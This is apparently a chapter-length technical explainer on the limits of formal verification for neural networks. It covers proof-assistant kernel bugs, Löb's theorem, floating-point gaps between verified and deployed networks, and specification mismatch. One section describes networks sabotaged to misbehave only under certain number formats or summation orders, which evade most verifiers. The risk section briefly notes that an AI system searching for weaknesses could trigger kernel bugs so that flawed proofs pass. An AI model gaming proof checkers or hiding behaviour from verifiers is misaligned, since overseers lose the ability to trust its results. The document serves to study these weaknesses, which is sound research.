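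The first bug came from a missing specification. The theorem did not mention archive files, so no proof about compression could have revealed the bug. The second was in the Lean runtime and affected every Lean program that used such arrays, regardless of what had been proved about the program. A verified network controller written in Lean would depend on the same runtime.

### Checking a proof with other programs

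The Lean Language Reference recommends stronger checks when a reader has less reason to trust a proof's author.

| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Lean's normal check in the editor | Finds incomplete proofs and honest errors in proof-search programs |
| The list of axioms | Reveals unfinished steps in earlier theorems, extra axioms and native evaluation |
| Replaying the stored proofs through the kernel | Finds theorems that a program added without a check |
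| Comparator | Protects against a proof that tampers with Lean or changes the meaning of the theorem |

Comparator starts from a statement the user wrote in a trusted file. It builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a malicious program can do no damage, and exports the proof as data. Outside the sandbox, it runs the kernel on the exported proof and checks whether the proved theorem matches the trusted statement. The user still has to trust the sandbox, comparator itself, the kernel, Lean's logic and the statement.

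Comparator therefore cannot help if the kernel accepts the exported proof by mistake, as it did with the Collatz disproof. The remedy is to run other checkers as well. Brossard, who wrote a security advisory about the bug, concluded that independent rechecking had not been enough here. De Moura concluded that it still works, because the disproof needed a separate bug in each of two programs, but that users must keep both programs up to date. The later bugs give some support to both conclusions.

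| Bug in Lean | Did other checkers catch it? |
|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter (July) | The current nanoda did. The old nanoda did not, because of its own bug. Lean4Lean had the same error as the kernel. |
| Answers that depended on earlier questions (September) | Nanoda and another checker did. |
| A test that returned "no" when it could not decide (September) | Nanoda did not. The developers believe that Lean4Lean did not have the bug. |
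| Counter that overflowed (September) | Checkers that do not use Lean's runtime were not affected. |

Programs written in different languages can still share a mistake. Lean4Lean, a checker written in Lean, had the July bug because its treatment of data types was translated from the official kernel. A new checker offers more protection if its developers work from the rules of the logic rather than existing code.

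Lean's developers run a public comparison of checkers, the Lean Kernel Arena. In late November 2026 it had 36 entries, some of them variants of the same program, written in languages including Rust, Haskell, Java and COBOL. The test suite contained 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all of them, but nine entries accepted at least one. A perfect score shows that a checker avoids the known mistakes, but it is only weak evidence that the checker avoids undiscovered ones.

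Rechecking can be fast. The official kernel took about 34 minutes of computing time to check Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, while the fastest checker in the comparison took about one minute.

*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) goes further by formally describing Lean's type theory, the logic on which Lean is based, and proving that parts of its checker follow that description. This ongoing work has already exposed one soundness bug, which has since been fixed. The checker can handle all of Mathlib and runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. In the Arena, it also rejected seven valid proofs, which is a failure of completeness rather than soundness. The shared July bug was in the treatment of data types, so the partial proof of correctness did not protect users against it.

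### What a system cannot prove about itself

Even a kernel with no bugs could implement an unsound logic. Theorems by Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb show that a proof assistant cannot rule this out by proving its own logic sound.

Both theorems concern a theory T, which is a set of axioms and rules of inference. An algorithm must be able to recognise the axioms, and T must include enough arithmetic. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the natural numbers, is enough. Derivations are finite lists of symbols, so numbers can encode them, and T can express the claim "there is a derivation of A in T", written □A.

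**Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.** If T is consistent, then T does not prove ¬□(0 = 1), the sentence that expresses its own consistency.

**Löb's theorem.** For every sentence A, if T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

The formula □A → A means that if A is derivable in T, then A is true. This is the soundness of T for the single sentence A. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this formula only if T can also prove A.

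The proof uses three facts about derivability:

- If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- T proves □A → □□A.

It also uses a sentence S that refers to its own derivability. Gödel's methods provide such a sentence, for which T proves that S is equivalent to □S → A. Now suppose that T proves □A → A. Then T also proves each of these lines:

1. □S → □(□S → A), from the equivalence and the first two facts
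2. □S → (□□S → □A), from line 1 and the second fact
3. □S → □□S, by the third fact
4. □S → □A, from lines 2 and 3
5. □S → A, from line 4 and the supposition
6. S, from line 5 and the equivalence
7. □S, from line 6 and the first fact
8. A, from lines 5 and 7

Gödel's theorem follows from Löb's theorem when A is 0 = 1. T proves that 0 = 1 is false, so within T the consistency sentence ¬□(0 = 1) is equivalent to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. If T proved the consistency sentence, then by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent.

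A proof that T is sound would also show that T cannot prove 0 = 1, so a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own soundness. A stronger theory may be able to prove it, which is why Benzmüller and Kirchner needed an extra assumption about sets. But the stronger theory must then be trusted too, and it cannot prove its own soundness either. Isabelle can prove the soundness theorem for first-order logic because Isabelle's own logic is stronger.

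These theorems give no reason to suspect that the logic of Lean or Isabelle is unsound. A logic's proof of its own consistency would not be good evidence anyway, because an inconsistent logic proves everything, including its own consistency. The theorems also do not prevent Carneiro from finishing his project. Lean can prove that a checker accepts only what Lean's rules allow, since that is a claim about a program, but proving that those rules never lead to a false statement requires assumptions beyond the rules.

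### How large the risk is

No reported result about a verified neural network has turned out to depend on a kernel bug. This is only modest evidence of safety, because there are few such results and attackers have had little reason to target them. Brossard notes that some certification schemes for security products and aircraft software accept formal proofs as evidence. A manufacturer that had used Lean for this would have to recheck its proofs with a corrected kernel.

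Verifiers without soundness proofs have a worse record. The average-pooling error made two of them approve networks with known counterexamples, without any attacker involved, whereas it mostly takes an attacker, or an AI system that searches for weaknesses, to trigger the known kernel bugs in Lean.

A kernel bug is also easier to deal with than most other failures. Engineers can recheck the saved proof with a corrected kernel or a different checker, and a proof that didn't rely on the bug will normally pass again. Rechecking won't help if the theorem forbids the wrong range of outputs, because every correct checker will accept its proof.

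The bugs described here were in Lean and Rocq, so they do not indicate how reliable Imandra or Dafny is. Dafny relies on an automatic solver, a kind of tool that the seL4 project trusts less than its proof assistant. An error in the proof tool may therefore be a greater concern for the Dafny certifier than for a proof that several small kernels have checked.

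## The difference between the verified network and the network that runs

Even a flawless proof checker confirms only statements about mathematical objects. The soundness theorems for verifiers cover networks that compute in exact real numbers, and almost no deployed network does. Cordeiro and colleagues call this difference the implementation gap. Hypothesis 3 of the conditional, that the formal model matches the deployed network, amounts to assuming that the gap does no harm.

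### Rounding and the order of operations

Most networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which stores each number as a whole number times a power of 2. In single precision, a common format for networks, the whole number has at most 24 binary digits. Single precision can therefore represent every whole number up to 2^24 (16,777,216), but only the even ones between 2^24 and 2^25. When the exact result of an operation falls between two representable numbers, the computer normally rounds it to the nearer one. If both are equally near, it usually picks the one whose last binary digit is 0.

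The number 2^24 + 1 lies halfway between 2^24 and 2^24 + 2, and the rule picks 2^24. In single precision, therefore,

(2^24 + 1) − 2^24 = 0

(2^24 − 2^24) + 1 = 1

Floating-point addition is not associative, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. In single precision with default rounding, (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 gives 0, while (2^24 − 2^24) + 1 gives 1. Double precision has 53 binary digits and gives 1 in both cases, but the same discrepancy appears when 2^53 replaces 2^24.

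Now suppose the toy network's last step adds 2^24 to the output and subtracts it again:

y = ((2·v2 − v1) + 2^24) − 2^24

In real numbers, this is the same function as before, so a verifier can still prove that the output is 1 at (0, 1), but in single precision the program returns 0. The classifier that labels an output "positive" when it is greater than 0 now never gives that label in the unit square, because every exact output there is at most 1 and rounding turns any positive output that small into 0. The earlier proof that the label stays "positive" around (0, 1) for every ε below 0.2 remains correct for the equations in real numbers.

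Rounding can also make the tank flood. If both inputs range over [0, 3], the exact output is at most 3, so a verifier can correctly answer that it never lies in [4, 5]. But at (0, 3) the program has to round 2^24 + 3, which lies halfway between 2^24 + 2 and 2^24 + 4. This time the rule rounds up, so the program returns 4.

Without the extra step, rounding is harmless in the toy network. For inputs in the unit square, no value in the calculation is larger than 3, and each rounding changes a result by at most one part in 2^24. The errors total less than 0.000001. The exact output is at most 1, so the computed output stays below 1.000001 and cannot reach 4. This proves that the program meets the specification, as long as it rounds in the usual way.

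### Counterexamples in running software

Zombori and colleagues exploited rounding inside a verifier. Rounding inside the network is a separate problem, and a verifier that computes exactly does not avoid it. Jia and Rinard (2020) first demonstrated this problem in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and checked robustness with the complete verifier MIPVerify. They then ran the networks using five methods from the PyTorch library for computing convolutions (layers that apply the same weighted sum at every position in an image), two on ordinary processors and three on graphics processors (GPUs).

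For each of the five methods, Jia and Rinard found pairs of images that contradicted the verifier. MIPVerify declared the network robust around the first image, but the program gave a different label to the second, which was within the permitted distance. The first image was a natural image that they had dimmed until the verifier's claim only just held. At that point, the scores of two classes could be so close that rounding decided between them. When they changed one pixel by less than a millionth, the outputs changed irregularly even though no neuron switched on or off. Because the five methods rounded differently, they had to search for counterexamples to each one separately.

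These images sat at the very edge of what the verifier would approve, which might suggest that rounding matters only there. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that the gap can be arbitrarily wide. They call a verifier theoretically sound if it correctly bounds the exact output, and practically sound if it bounds every output that the deployed program can produce. Their proof that one does not imply the other needs only sums of constants. Take, in single precision,

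1 + 1 + 2^24 − 2^24.

In single precision, a verifier that evaluates 1 + 1 + 2^24 − 2^24 from left to right gets 2, then 2^24 + 2, then 2. No step needs rounding, so interval arithmetic returns [2, 2], which is correct. A machine that starts with 2^24 and adds each 1 separately rounds back to 2^24 both times. It then subtracts 2^24 and gets 0, which is outside the interval.

Szász and colleagues prove that in any environment that allows every order of addition, interval arithmetic misses a possible output for some sum and some order. DeepPoly and CROWN have the same flaw because, on sums of constants, they reduce to interval arithmetic. If the program always adds in one known order, interval arithmetic covers its output when it uses the same order, precision and rounding. If the order varies, the verifier needs the orders that give the smallest and largest results. Sorting the numbers by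 size does not always find them, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the problem is NP-hard.

To test real verifiers, the researchers made altered versions of an MNIST network that misbehaved only with a particular number format or order of summation. The altered networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly when the misbehaviour was inactive and 0.11% when it was active. The researchers ran the order-dependent networks in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, two kinds of processor, and batches of 1 or 10 images. They also gave the altered networks to eight verifiers in ten configurations.

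| What activates the hidden behaviour | Environments where it was active | Verifier configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | Those with the chosen format | 10 of 10 |
| Order of summation, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of summation, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of summation, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

The accuracy of one of these networks rose from 0.11% to 98.11% when PyTorch processed 10 images at a time on a GPU instead of 1. An engineer could easily change the batch size without thinking of it as a change to the network.

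Nine of the ten configurations computed in double precision and received a network that misbehaves in single precision. That network behaves normally in exact arithmetic, so a "holds" answer could be correct for the formal model even if the property fails in a single-precision deployment. The hardest network never misbehaved in the eight environments. It shows that the verifiers miss some orders of summation, but not that those orders occur in common software.

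All of this requires an attacker who supplies the weights. Someone who trained the network and has no reason to suspect sabotage needs to know how much ordinary rounding matters.

### A margin for rounding error

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured this difference for the Dafny certifier described earlier, which computes in exact fractions. The certifier's Lipschitz bound is cautious, but it does not always leave enough room for rounding in the network. On each of three networks, for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, Murray found 30 certified inputs with a nearby input that the single-precision program labels differently.

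The distances were between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6, far below the certifier's standard distances for these networks, which are 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141. With half-precision arithmetic, which has 11 binary digits of precision, the distances rose to between 4 × 10^−4 and 9 × 10^−3. Murray also searched for counterexamples among ordinary images at the standard distances and found none. The search was not exhaustive, but it suggests that the original certificates are good enough in practice for these networks.

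The result changed when Murray altered the networks' constants so that rounding errors grew about a million times larger on MNIST while the exact function stayed nearly the same. The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, down from 98.40%, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of these, Murray found another ordinary image within the standard distance that the network labeled differently. Murray found 204 such cases for Fashion MNIST (2.5% of the approved images) and 370 for CIFAR-10 (7.9%), and more may exist in all three datasets.

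None of this contradicts the theorem about the Dafny certifier, which assumes exact scores and applies only to the exact network. The theorem does not cover the network that runs, because rounding can change the scores at both the certified input x and the nearby input x'.

Murray's corrected test has an allowance for each. Let m(x) be the exact margin at x, the highest score minus the score of some other class, and let c(x) be the margin that the program computes. Let L be a Lipschitz bound for the exact margin. E1 bounds the rounding error at x, and E2 bounds it at every input within distance ε of x. Then

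- m(x) ≥ c(x) − E1,
- m(x') ≥ m(x) − L·ε,
- c(x') ≥ m(x') − E2.

Combining these gives

c(x') ≥ c(x) − L·ε − E1 − E2.

If the right side is positive for every other class, the running program gives x' the same label as x. The old test was the same except that it left out E1 and E2.

The program itself has no Lipschitz bound in general, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. In the altered toy network, the output jumps from 0 at (0, 1) to 2 at (0, 1 + 2^−23), although these inputs are only about 0.00000012 apart.

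The allowances come from another induction over the layers. Each layer can multiply the error it receives by, in single precision, little more than its spectral norm, and it adds rounding error in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles. The certifier must also show that no number in any layer exceeds the largest the format can store, since the error bound fails if one does. In the altered toy network, the step that adds 2^24 can introduce an error of about 1. E1 and E2 are then each about 1, so the computed output must be greater than 2 to pass the test. At (0, 1) the computed output is 0, so the corrected test rejects it.

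The bound on the rounding error in a weighted sum holds for every order of addition, so it avoids the problem that Szász and colleagues found with following a single order. However, Murray's machine-checked version of the proof assumes that the program adds the terms from one end to the other.

The corrected test is stricter, so it certifies fewer inputs. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified by the old test, the corrected test, and a version that also uses measurements. To make these measurements, the certifier runs the same network in double precision and compares the results with the single-precision values. It still adds a proved allowance for rounding in the double-precision run. HIGGS contains particle-physics data, and the EMNIST sets contain handwritten characters.

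| Network | ε | Exact arithmetic assumed | Corrected test | Corrected test with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

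CIFAR-10 loses far more than the others. The allowance for rounding grows with the size of the input, while the allowance for the perturbation grows with ε. On CIFAR-10, the size of the input plus ε is about 207 times ε, compared with 35 times for the 62-class EMNIST network. The size of the network does not explain the difference, since that EMNIST network has the same architecture and loses little more than one percentage point.

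The corrected certifier rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted. It approved nothing on the sabotaged networks at the standard distances or on any network in half precision. An older tool that accounts for rounding, the GPU version of DeepPoly, fared worse in single precision. On CIFAR-10, 0.02% of test images were both classified correctly by the network and proved robust by the tool, compared with 41.26% when rounding was negligible.

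Murray proved the theory in Rocq, with a few standard facts about spectral norms as axioms, but the certifier is a Python program of about 2,000 lines that nobody has proved correct. The Dafny certifier's code has a machine-checked proof, but the proof assumes exact arithmetic. No tool yet combines verified code with a proof that covers floating-point arithmetic.

The new theorem excludes activation functions that round, such as sigmoid and tanh, and assumes that the program handles extremely small numbers in the standard way. TensorFlow's single-precision code replaces these numbers with 0, so Murray ran the experiments with the NumPy library instead. A pen-and-paper extension of the theorem covers TensorFlow's behaviour.

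### Export, preprocessing and GPU code

Besides rounding, exporting a network can make the verified and running networks differ. Engineers usually train a network in one program and export it to a file for the verifier. Some export tools record the operations of a single run, so they miss any branch the run did not take. The meaning of an ONNX file also depends on which version of the ONNX operators it uses. Suppose an export tool swaps the toy network's two inputs. At (0, 1), the verified equations give 1 but the exported network gives −2. The output still never lies in [4, 5], because swapping the coordinates maps the unit square to itself, but the label at (0, 1) is wrong.

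Other code usually prepares the input before the network receives it, for example by cropping a photograph or rescaling its pixels. A verifier starts from the numbers this code produces. If the deployed program reverses the order of the colour channels, a robustness proof may concern images that the network never receives. George and colleagues point out that such mistakes are dangerous because everything continues to run. Similarly, a certificate that assumes the wrong padding at the edge of an image is still valid, but it covers a different computation from the one the deployed network performs.

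GPU software often replaces several operations with one fused routine that does the same work while moving less data. The fused routine may round at different points from the operations it replaces. Many GPU routines also divide a sum among parallel threads, which can finish in a different order each time, so the same program may return slightly different results for the same input.

A theorem about a fused operation may not cover the routine that runs. In TorchLean, George and colleagues prove that FlashAttention, a fused version of an operation used in language models, equals the ordinary operation. In their simplified listing, they define the fused operation as the ordinary one, so the equality holds by definition. They state that the theorem does not verify any GPU program, and they test the GPU routine against the ordinary calculation.

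### What TorchLean proves and what it assumes

TorchLean tries to keep these differences visible by using one description of a network for everything. The description is the ordered list of operations mentioned earlier, called a graph. TorchLean can run the graph, differentiate it for training, and compute bounds on it. The same graph can also use different kinds of numbers:

- exact real numbers, for theorems,
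- intervals and linear bounds, for verification,
- real numbers that TorchLean rounds after every operation, for proofs about rounding error,
- IEEE32Exec, a definition in Lean of single-precision arithmetic down to the individual bits,
- the processor's own floating-point numbers, for speed.

IEEE32Exec covers cases that a simple rounding rule omits, such as infinities and "not a number", the result of operations like 0/0. Because it is an ordinary Lean definition, people can prove theorems about it. George and colleagues prove that its basic operations agree with rounded real arithmetic as long as no result is infinite or "not a number".

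The connection between these definitions and a physical processor remains an assumption. The main parts of the system have the following status.

| Part of TorchLean | Status |
|---|---|
| Meaning of the graph | Defined in Lean |
| Correct derivatives for training | Proved for real numbers, if the rule for each operation is correct |
| Translation from a program to the graph | Proved for a restricted class of programs |
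| Bounding rules | Proved for some operations |
| Certificates | Checked by a Lean program, parts of which have proofs |
| IEEE32Exec agrees with rounded real arithmetic | Proved for finite results |
| External verifiers | Outside the proof; Lean has to check what they produce |
| Processor and GPU code agree with IEEE32Exec | Assumed |

George and colleagues tested TorchLean on 30 MNIST tasks in the VNN-COMP contest format. Interval propagation in Lean proved none of them. Linear bounds proved 6, in about 14 or 23 seconds depending on the method. An external program that produces bounds reported 13 as proved in about 8 seconds, but its answers count as TorchLean results only once Lean has checked them.

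In another test, Lean checked bounds for a classifier of 8-by-8-pixel digits. The classifier labelled 349 of 360 test images correctly, and the checker certified 318 as robust when each pixel could change by up to 0.02. This case is easy because the classifier is a single layer of weighted sums, with no on and off patterns to consider.

George and colleagues describe the 6 MNIST results as verified by Lean, but they also write that the program recomputed the bounds with Lean's fast runtime numbers, which they explain elsewhere are opaque to Lean's kernel. The processor does the arithmetic on these numbers, and the logic contains no definition from which the kernel could derive that 1 + 1 is 2 for them.

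This limits what the six results can prove. In Lean, proving that a network meets its specification requires a proof that a successful check implies the specification and a proof that the check succeeds. The kernel can normally supply the second proof by evaluating the check, but it cannot evaluate opaque numbers. A user could add an axiom that the compiled result is correct, as native evaluation does, but the theorem would then depend on the compiler and the processor.

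Rounding also affects the proof that a successful check implies the specification. In double precision, the usual rule rounds 2^53 + 1 down to 2^53, so a program that follows it can report an upper limit that is too low. A sound program would round upper limits up and lower limits down. TorchLean has proved interval operations that round this way with IEEE32Exec, but the MNIST test used the faster numbers.

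The 6 results establish that a Lean program recomputed the bounds in rounded arithmetic and that the bounds passed. If the compiler and processor worked correctly, and if the rounding errors were smaller than the margin by which the bounds passed, then the exact network meets its specification in those 6 cases. This is useful evidence, but it is not a theorem verified by the kernel. A claim about the network in single precision would need a further argument about the network's own rounding. In their appendix, George and colleagues use "proved" for a Lean theorem and "checked" for the result of running a Lean program, and the MNIST results are "checked".

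A different experiment suggests a reason for using faster arithmetic. It trained a neural controller together with a function meant to show that the controlled system settles down, then searched for states where this fails. One stage of the search took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with IEEE32Exec, roughly 80,000 times as long. This compares two whole systems, so the bit-level arithmetic may not account for all the difference. But a user who wants results that the kernel can reason about may have to accept a very large slowdown.

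### Ways to close the gap

An error margin like Murray's adds a proved allowance for rounding without changing the deployed network. It works well when the network's rounding errors are small compared with its margins, but it can't certify anything in half precision, which engineers often choose for speed. Murray expects that it would help to account for GPUs that multiply in half precision and add in single precision.

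Fixed-point arithmetic changes the network instead. The program stores every number as a whole number of small units, such as hundredths. Whole-number addition is exact and associative as long as the results fit in the available space, so the order of summation no longer matters. In hundredths, the toy network's output at (0, 1) is 100. Adding 2^24, which is 1,677,721,600 hundredths, and then subtracting it gives 100, and all these numbers fit in 32 bits. Multiplication may still need rounding, but by a known amount. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a route to practically sound verification, and Jia and Rinard also suggest networks that avoid floating point. However, converting a trained network changes its weights, so the proof has to be about the converted network.

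Libraries of machine-checked results about floating-point arithmetic make either kind of proof easier, because researchers don't have to prove the same facts again. Flocq, a library for Rocq, separates the set of representable numbers from the rule for rounding to them, and TorchLean follows its design. LAProof, also for Rocq, contains proved error bounds for operations such as weighted sums, and Murray's proof builds on it. These libraries do not show that a particular chip or GPU routine follows the rules they describe.

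Proof at the level of machine code goes further, because it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. The seL4 project and the prover Milawa have proofs of this kind. In 2026, DeepMind verified a binary for the messaging service Signal, but that binary is cryptographic code, not a learned system. Networks are harder to verify this way because the proof would have to account for rounding at every step. On a GPU, it would also have to cover the libraries and scheduling that determine the order of summation.

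### Proof and the physical machine

Even a proof about machine code uses a formal model of the processor. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that no proof can cover the processor itself. People can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program is a physical process, and whether it does what the algorithm describes depends on causes such as heat, wear and faulty wiring. Only observation can provide evidence about those causes, and it never gives the certainty of a proof. In Fetzer's view, people who spoke of verifying programs were using the word "program" for both the algorithm and the physical process.

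One reply is that engineers can state their assumptions about the hardware and test them. In TorchLean, a theorem about a deployed network can carry an explicit hypothesis that the processor's addition, multiplication and ReLU agree with IEEE32Exec. Murray tested whether the program that ran the networks followed the arithmetic that the theory assumes. These assumptions are much smaller claims than "the network is safe". They concern a few operations, and the same tests serve every network that runs on the machine.

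Some of the tests can be exhaustive. Single precision has 2^32 bit patterns, about 4.3 billion, so a computer can try ReLU on all of them. Addition takes two numbers, which gives 2^64 pairs. At a billion pairs a second, a complete test would take about 585 years, so engineers have to test a sample and rely on the manufacturer's own checks for the rest. Fetzer's argument also implies that a chip that passes every test may still fail later.

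## Whether the specification says what was meant

Even if the proof is correct and rounding does no harm, the guarantee covers only what the specification expresses. Hypothesis 4 of the conditional requires the specification to match what its writers meant by "safe". This requirement is especially hard to meet for trained networks, because engineers often train a network when they can't write down what they want.

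Engineers building a network that recognises stop signs would like to prove that it answers "stop sign" whenever the picture shows one. To state this formally, they would need a formula that picks out, from pixel values alone, the pictures that show a stop sign. But a program could evaluate that formula directly, and nobody would need the network. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) likewise argue in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that writing a proper specification of the inputs by hand is no easier than programming the solution directly. Researchers therefore prove a substitute property that they can write down, most often local robustness.

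### What a robustness proof leaves out

Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "data manifold" for the inputs a network will receive in operation. Usually nobody has a precise definition of this set, so specifications approximate it with a small region around each known example. A robustness proof for one photograph of a stop sign covers pictures that differ slightly from that photograph, but not a photograph of another stop sign.

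People have to choose ε and the distance measure, which together determine what counts as "slightly". Most research on images limits the change to each pixel separately. If the camera moves a little, some pixels along the edges of the sign may change from black to white, which exceeds a small limit even though a person sees the same sign. Straight-line distance, which combines the changes to all pixels, can also fail to match what a person sees. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple. They then added random noise of the same straight-line size to the original photograph, and the noise was imperceptible, so any ε large enough to allow the noise also allows the pineapple.

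A network can also be robust around an input it misclassifies. At (1, 0), the toy classifier outputs −2, so it labels the point "not positive". Within the unit square, that label stays the same for every ε up to 0.8. If the correct label is "positive", the classifier is wrong at this point but robust over a region about four times as wide as the one around (0, 1).

Researchers can allow for this in experiments by counting only the test images that the network labels correctly, but once the network is in use, nobody has the correct label to compare with. The theorem about the Dafny certifier, for example, holds whether or not the certified class is correct.

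### Regions too small to reach new inputs

Geng and colleagues examined how far robustness proofs around known images extend to new ones. They measured the distance between each pair of MNIST images of the same digit. For every digit, even the closest pair differed in some pixel by significantly more than 0.05, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. The largest change per pixel (ε) allowed in the 2021 VNN-COMP contest was 0.05. Proofs with that ε around all the training images would therefore cover 0% of the test images.

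As ε grows, the region around a training image soon includes images that the network misclassifies. Geng and colleagues show a test image of a 1 and the training image closest to it. Some change of at most 0.2 per pixel makes the network classify that training image as an 8, and the test image differs from it by more than 0.2 in at least one pixel. A region large enough to contain the test image would also contain the misclassified one, so no sound verifier could approve it.

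One proposed alternative bases the specification on the network's own neurons. The pattern for each digit requires a neuron to be on if it was on for at least a share δ of that digit's training images, and off if it was on for at most 1 − δ of them. The pattern ignores all other neurons. Marabou then tries to prove that the network gives the right digit for every input that follows the pattern.

In the toy network, for example, whenever the second neuron is off, y = −v1, which is never positive, so the label is "not positive". This holds for every pair of real numbers that turns the neuron off, so one short proof covers half the plane.

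For the digit 1, Marabou completed the proof with δ = 0.99. The table shows how many test images follow the pattern for different values of δ.

| δ | Images of a 1 that follow the pattern, out of 1,135 | Images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

The verified pattern covers 84% of the test images of a 1, up from 0%. But the theorem is still only about the network, which it proves outputs "1" whenever its neurons are in a certain state. A network trained on wrong labels would also have patterns, and Marabou might verify them. The evidence that this pattern corresponds to the digit comes from the counts in the table, which are ordinary test results. The follow-up *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) also uses such patterns, because the inputs of one class can form an irregular shape that boxes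 around known examples fit badly.

### Regions large enough to contain other digits

Some MNIST networks are robust to much larger changes. Tramèr and colleagues tested one with a proof that it labels at least 87% of the test images correctly even if every pixel changes by up to 0.4. They suspected that changes of this size could turn one digit into another.

Their program took a test image and searched the data for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. It used this image to alter the original within the limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

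Everyone agreed on the label for 98 of 100 unaltered images. With the limit at 0.4, the program's alterations changed the label people gave for 37% of its images, and the hand-made alterations changed it for 88%. The certified network kept the original label on 96% of the program's 100 images, roughly as expected from its proof. It agreed with the people on only 63% of those images and 12% of the hand-made ones.

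The proof was correct, but some of its regions contained images that people read as different digits. A robustness proof for such a region establishes that the network gives every image in it the same label, so it also establishes that some of those labels are wrong. Suppose that "positive" is meant to be the right label in the toy example only when x1 is below 0.1. The robustness proof around (0, 1) with ε = 0.15 covers the point (0.12, 0.95), where the output is 0.47, so the network provably gives the wrong label there.

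Training for robustness made these errors more common. With the limit at 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people on 33% of the images whose label had changed, while a network trained to resist changes of that size agreed on none.

A better distance measure would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as the original task. Suppose that, under some distance measure, every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. A program could then store one labelled example of each class and give any new image the label of the nearest example. It would never make a mistake, so a perfect distance measure would provide a perfect classifier.

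Their experiments used MNIST because it was the only image set on which researchers could make networks robust to such large changes. The usual limits for colour photographs are far smaller, so changes within them are less likely to alter what a picture shows. But even MNIST networks trained with ε below 0.1 did worse than an ordinary network on the altered images. A very small ε also brings back the problem Geng and colleagues found, because the regions then contain hardly any new images.

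### Certificates for misclassified images

Some systems issue a robustness certificate with each answer, and a user may take the certificate as a sign that the answer is right. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) set out to produce images that looked normal but received both a wrong label and a strong certificate.

An ordinary attack makes the smallest change that alters the label, so the resulting image lies close to the boundary between two classes, where certificates are weak or absent. Ghiasi and colleagues made larger changes that moved the image well inside the wrong class. They kept these changes hard to notice by favouring smooth ones that lightened or darkened all three colour channels by similar amounts. In one case, the classifier labelled a subtly altered photograph of a black swan "hook".

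They first attacked randomised smoothing. This method adds random noise to many copies of an image, has the network label each copy, and certifies a larger distance the more the labels agree. On CIFAR-10, the altered images received larger average certificates than natural images at all four noise levels (0.65 against 0.47 at one level). On ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, their average was higher only at the lowest of three noise levels, and only slightly (0.31 against 0.30).

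They also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP, which certifies answers by bound propagation. The table gives the limits in steps of pixel brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255, and the percentages as averages over several networks.

| Networks | Limit | Natural images labelled correctly and certified | Altered images labelled wrongly and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 small | 2 | 42% | 46% |
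| 8 large | 2 | 46% | 50% |
| 9 small | 8 | 28% | 33% |
| 8 large | 8 | 29% | 33% |

On average, then, a mislabelled image from the attackers was more likely to receive a certificate than a natural image was to receive both a correct label and a certificate. No certificate was false, because each altered image lay outside the certified region of its original photograph, and its own certificate guaranteed only that nearby images would get the same label.

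Certificates can help an attacker, because they give the minimum distance to an input with a different label. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses this information. The attack found the smallest successful change to an input 74% more often than comparable attacks, and its typical change was over 10% smaller.

### Physical units and scaled numbers

For a controller with a few measured inputs, engineers can state what they want in metres and seconds, without having to define something like a stop sign. But networks train best on numbers in a standard range, so the verifier usually receives only the scaled measurements.

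Suppose the toy controller reads two water levels between 0 and 5 metres and divides each by 5. Readings of 0 and 5 metres become (0, 1), and the output is 1. If a programmer forgets the division, the network receives (0, 5). Then v1 = 5, v2 = 5 and y = 2·5 − 5 = 5, which is in the forbidden range, so the tank floods. The theorem is still true because it covers only inputs in the unit square, and (0, 5) is outside it.

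Engineers need a proof that connects the two levels, such as the second of the three lemmas that Cordeiro and colleagues describe. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to produce this proof. Neural network verifiers cannot handle arbitrary conversion code, and writing out the property of the scaled numbers by hand in a proof assistant is impractical for large inputs. The usual workaround was to write the specification three times, for training, the verifier and the proof assistant, and to judge informally that the versions agreed.

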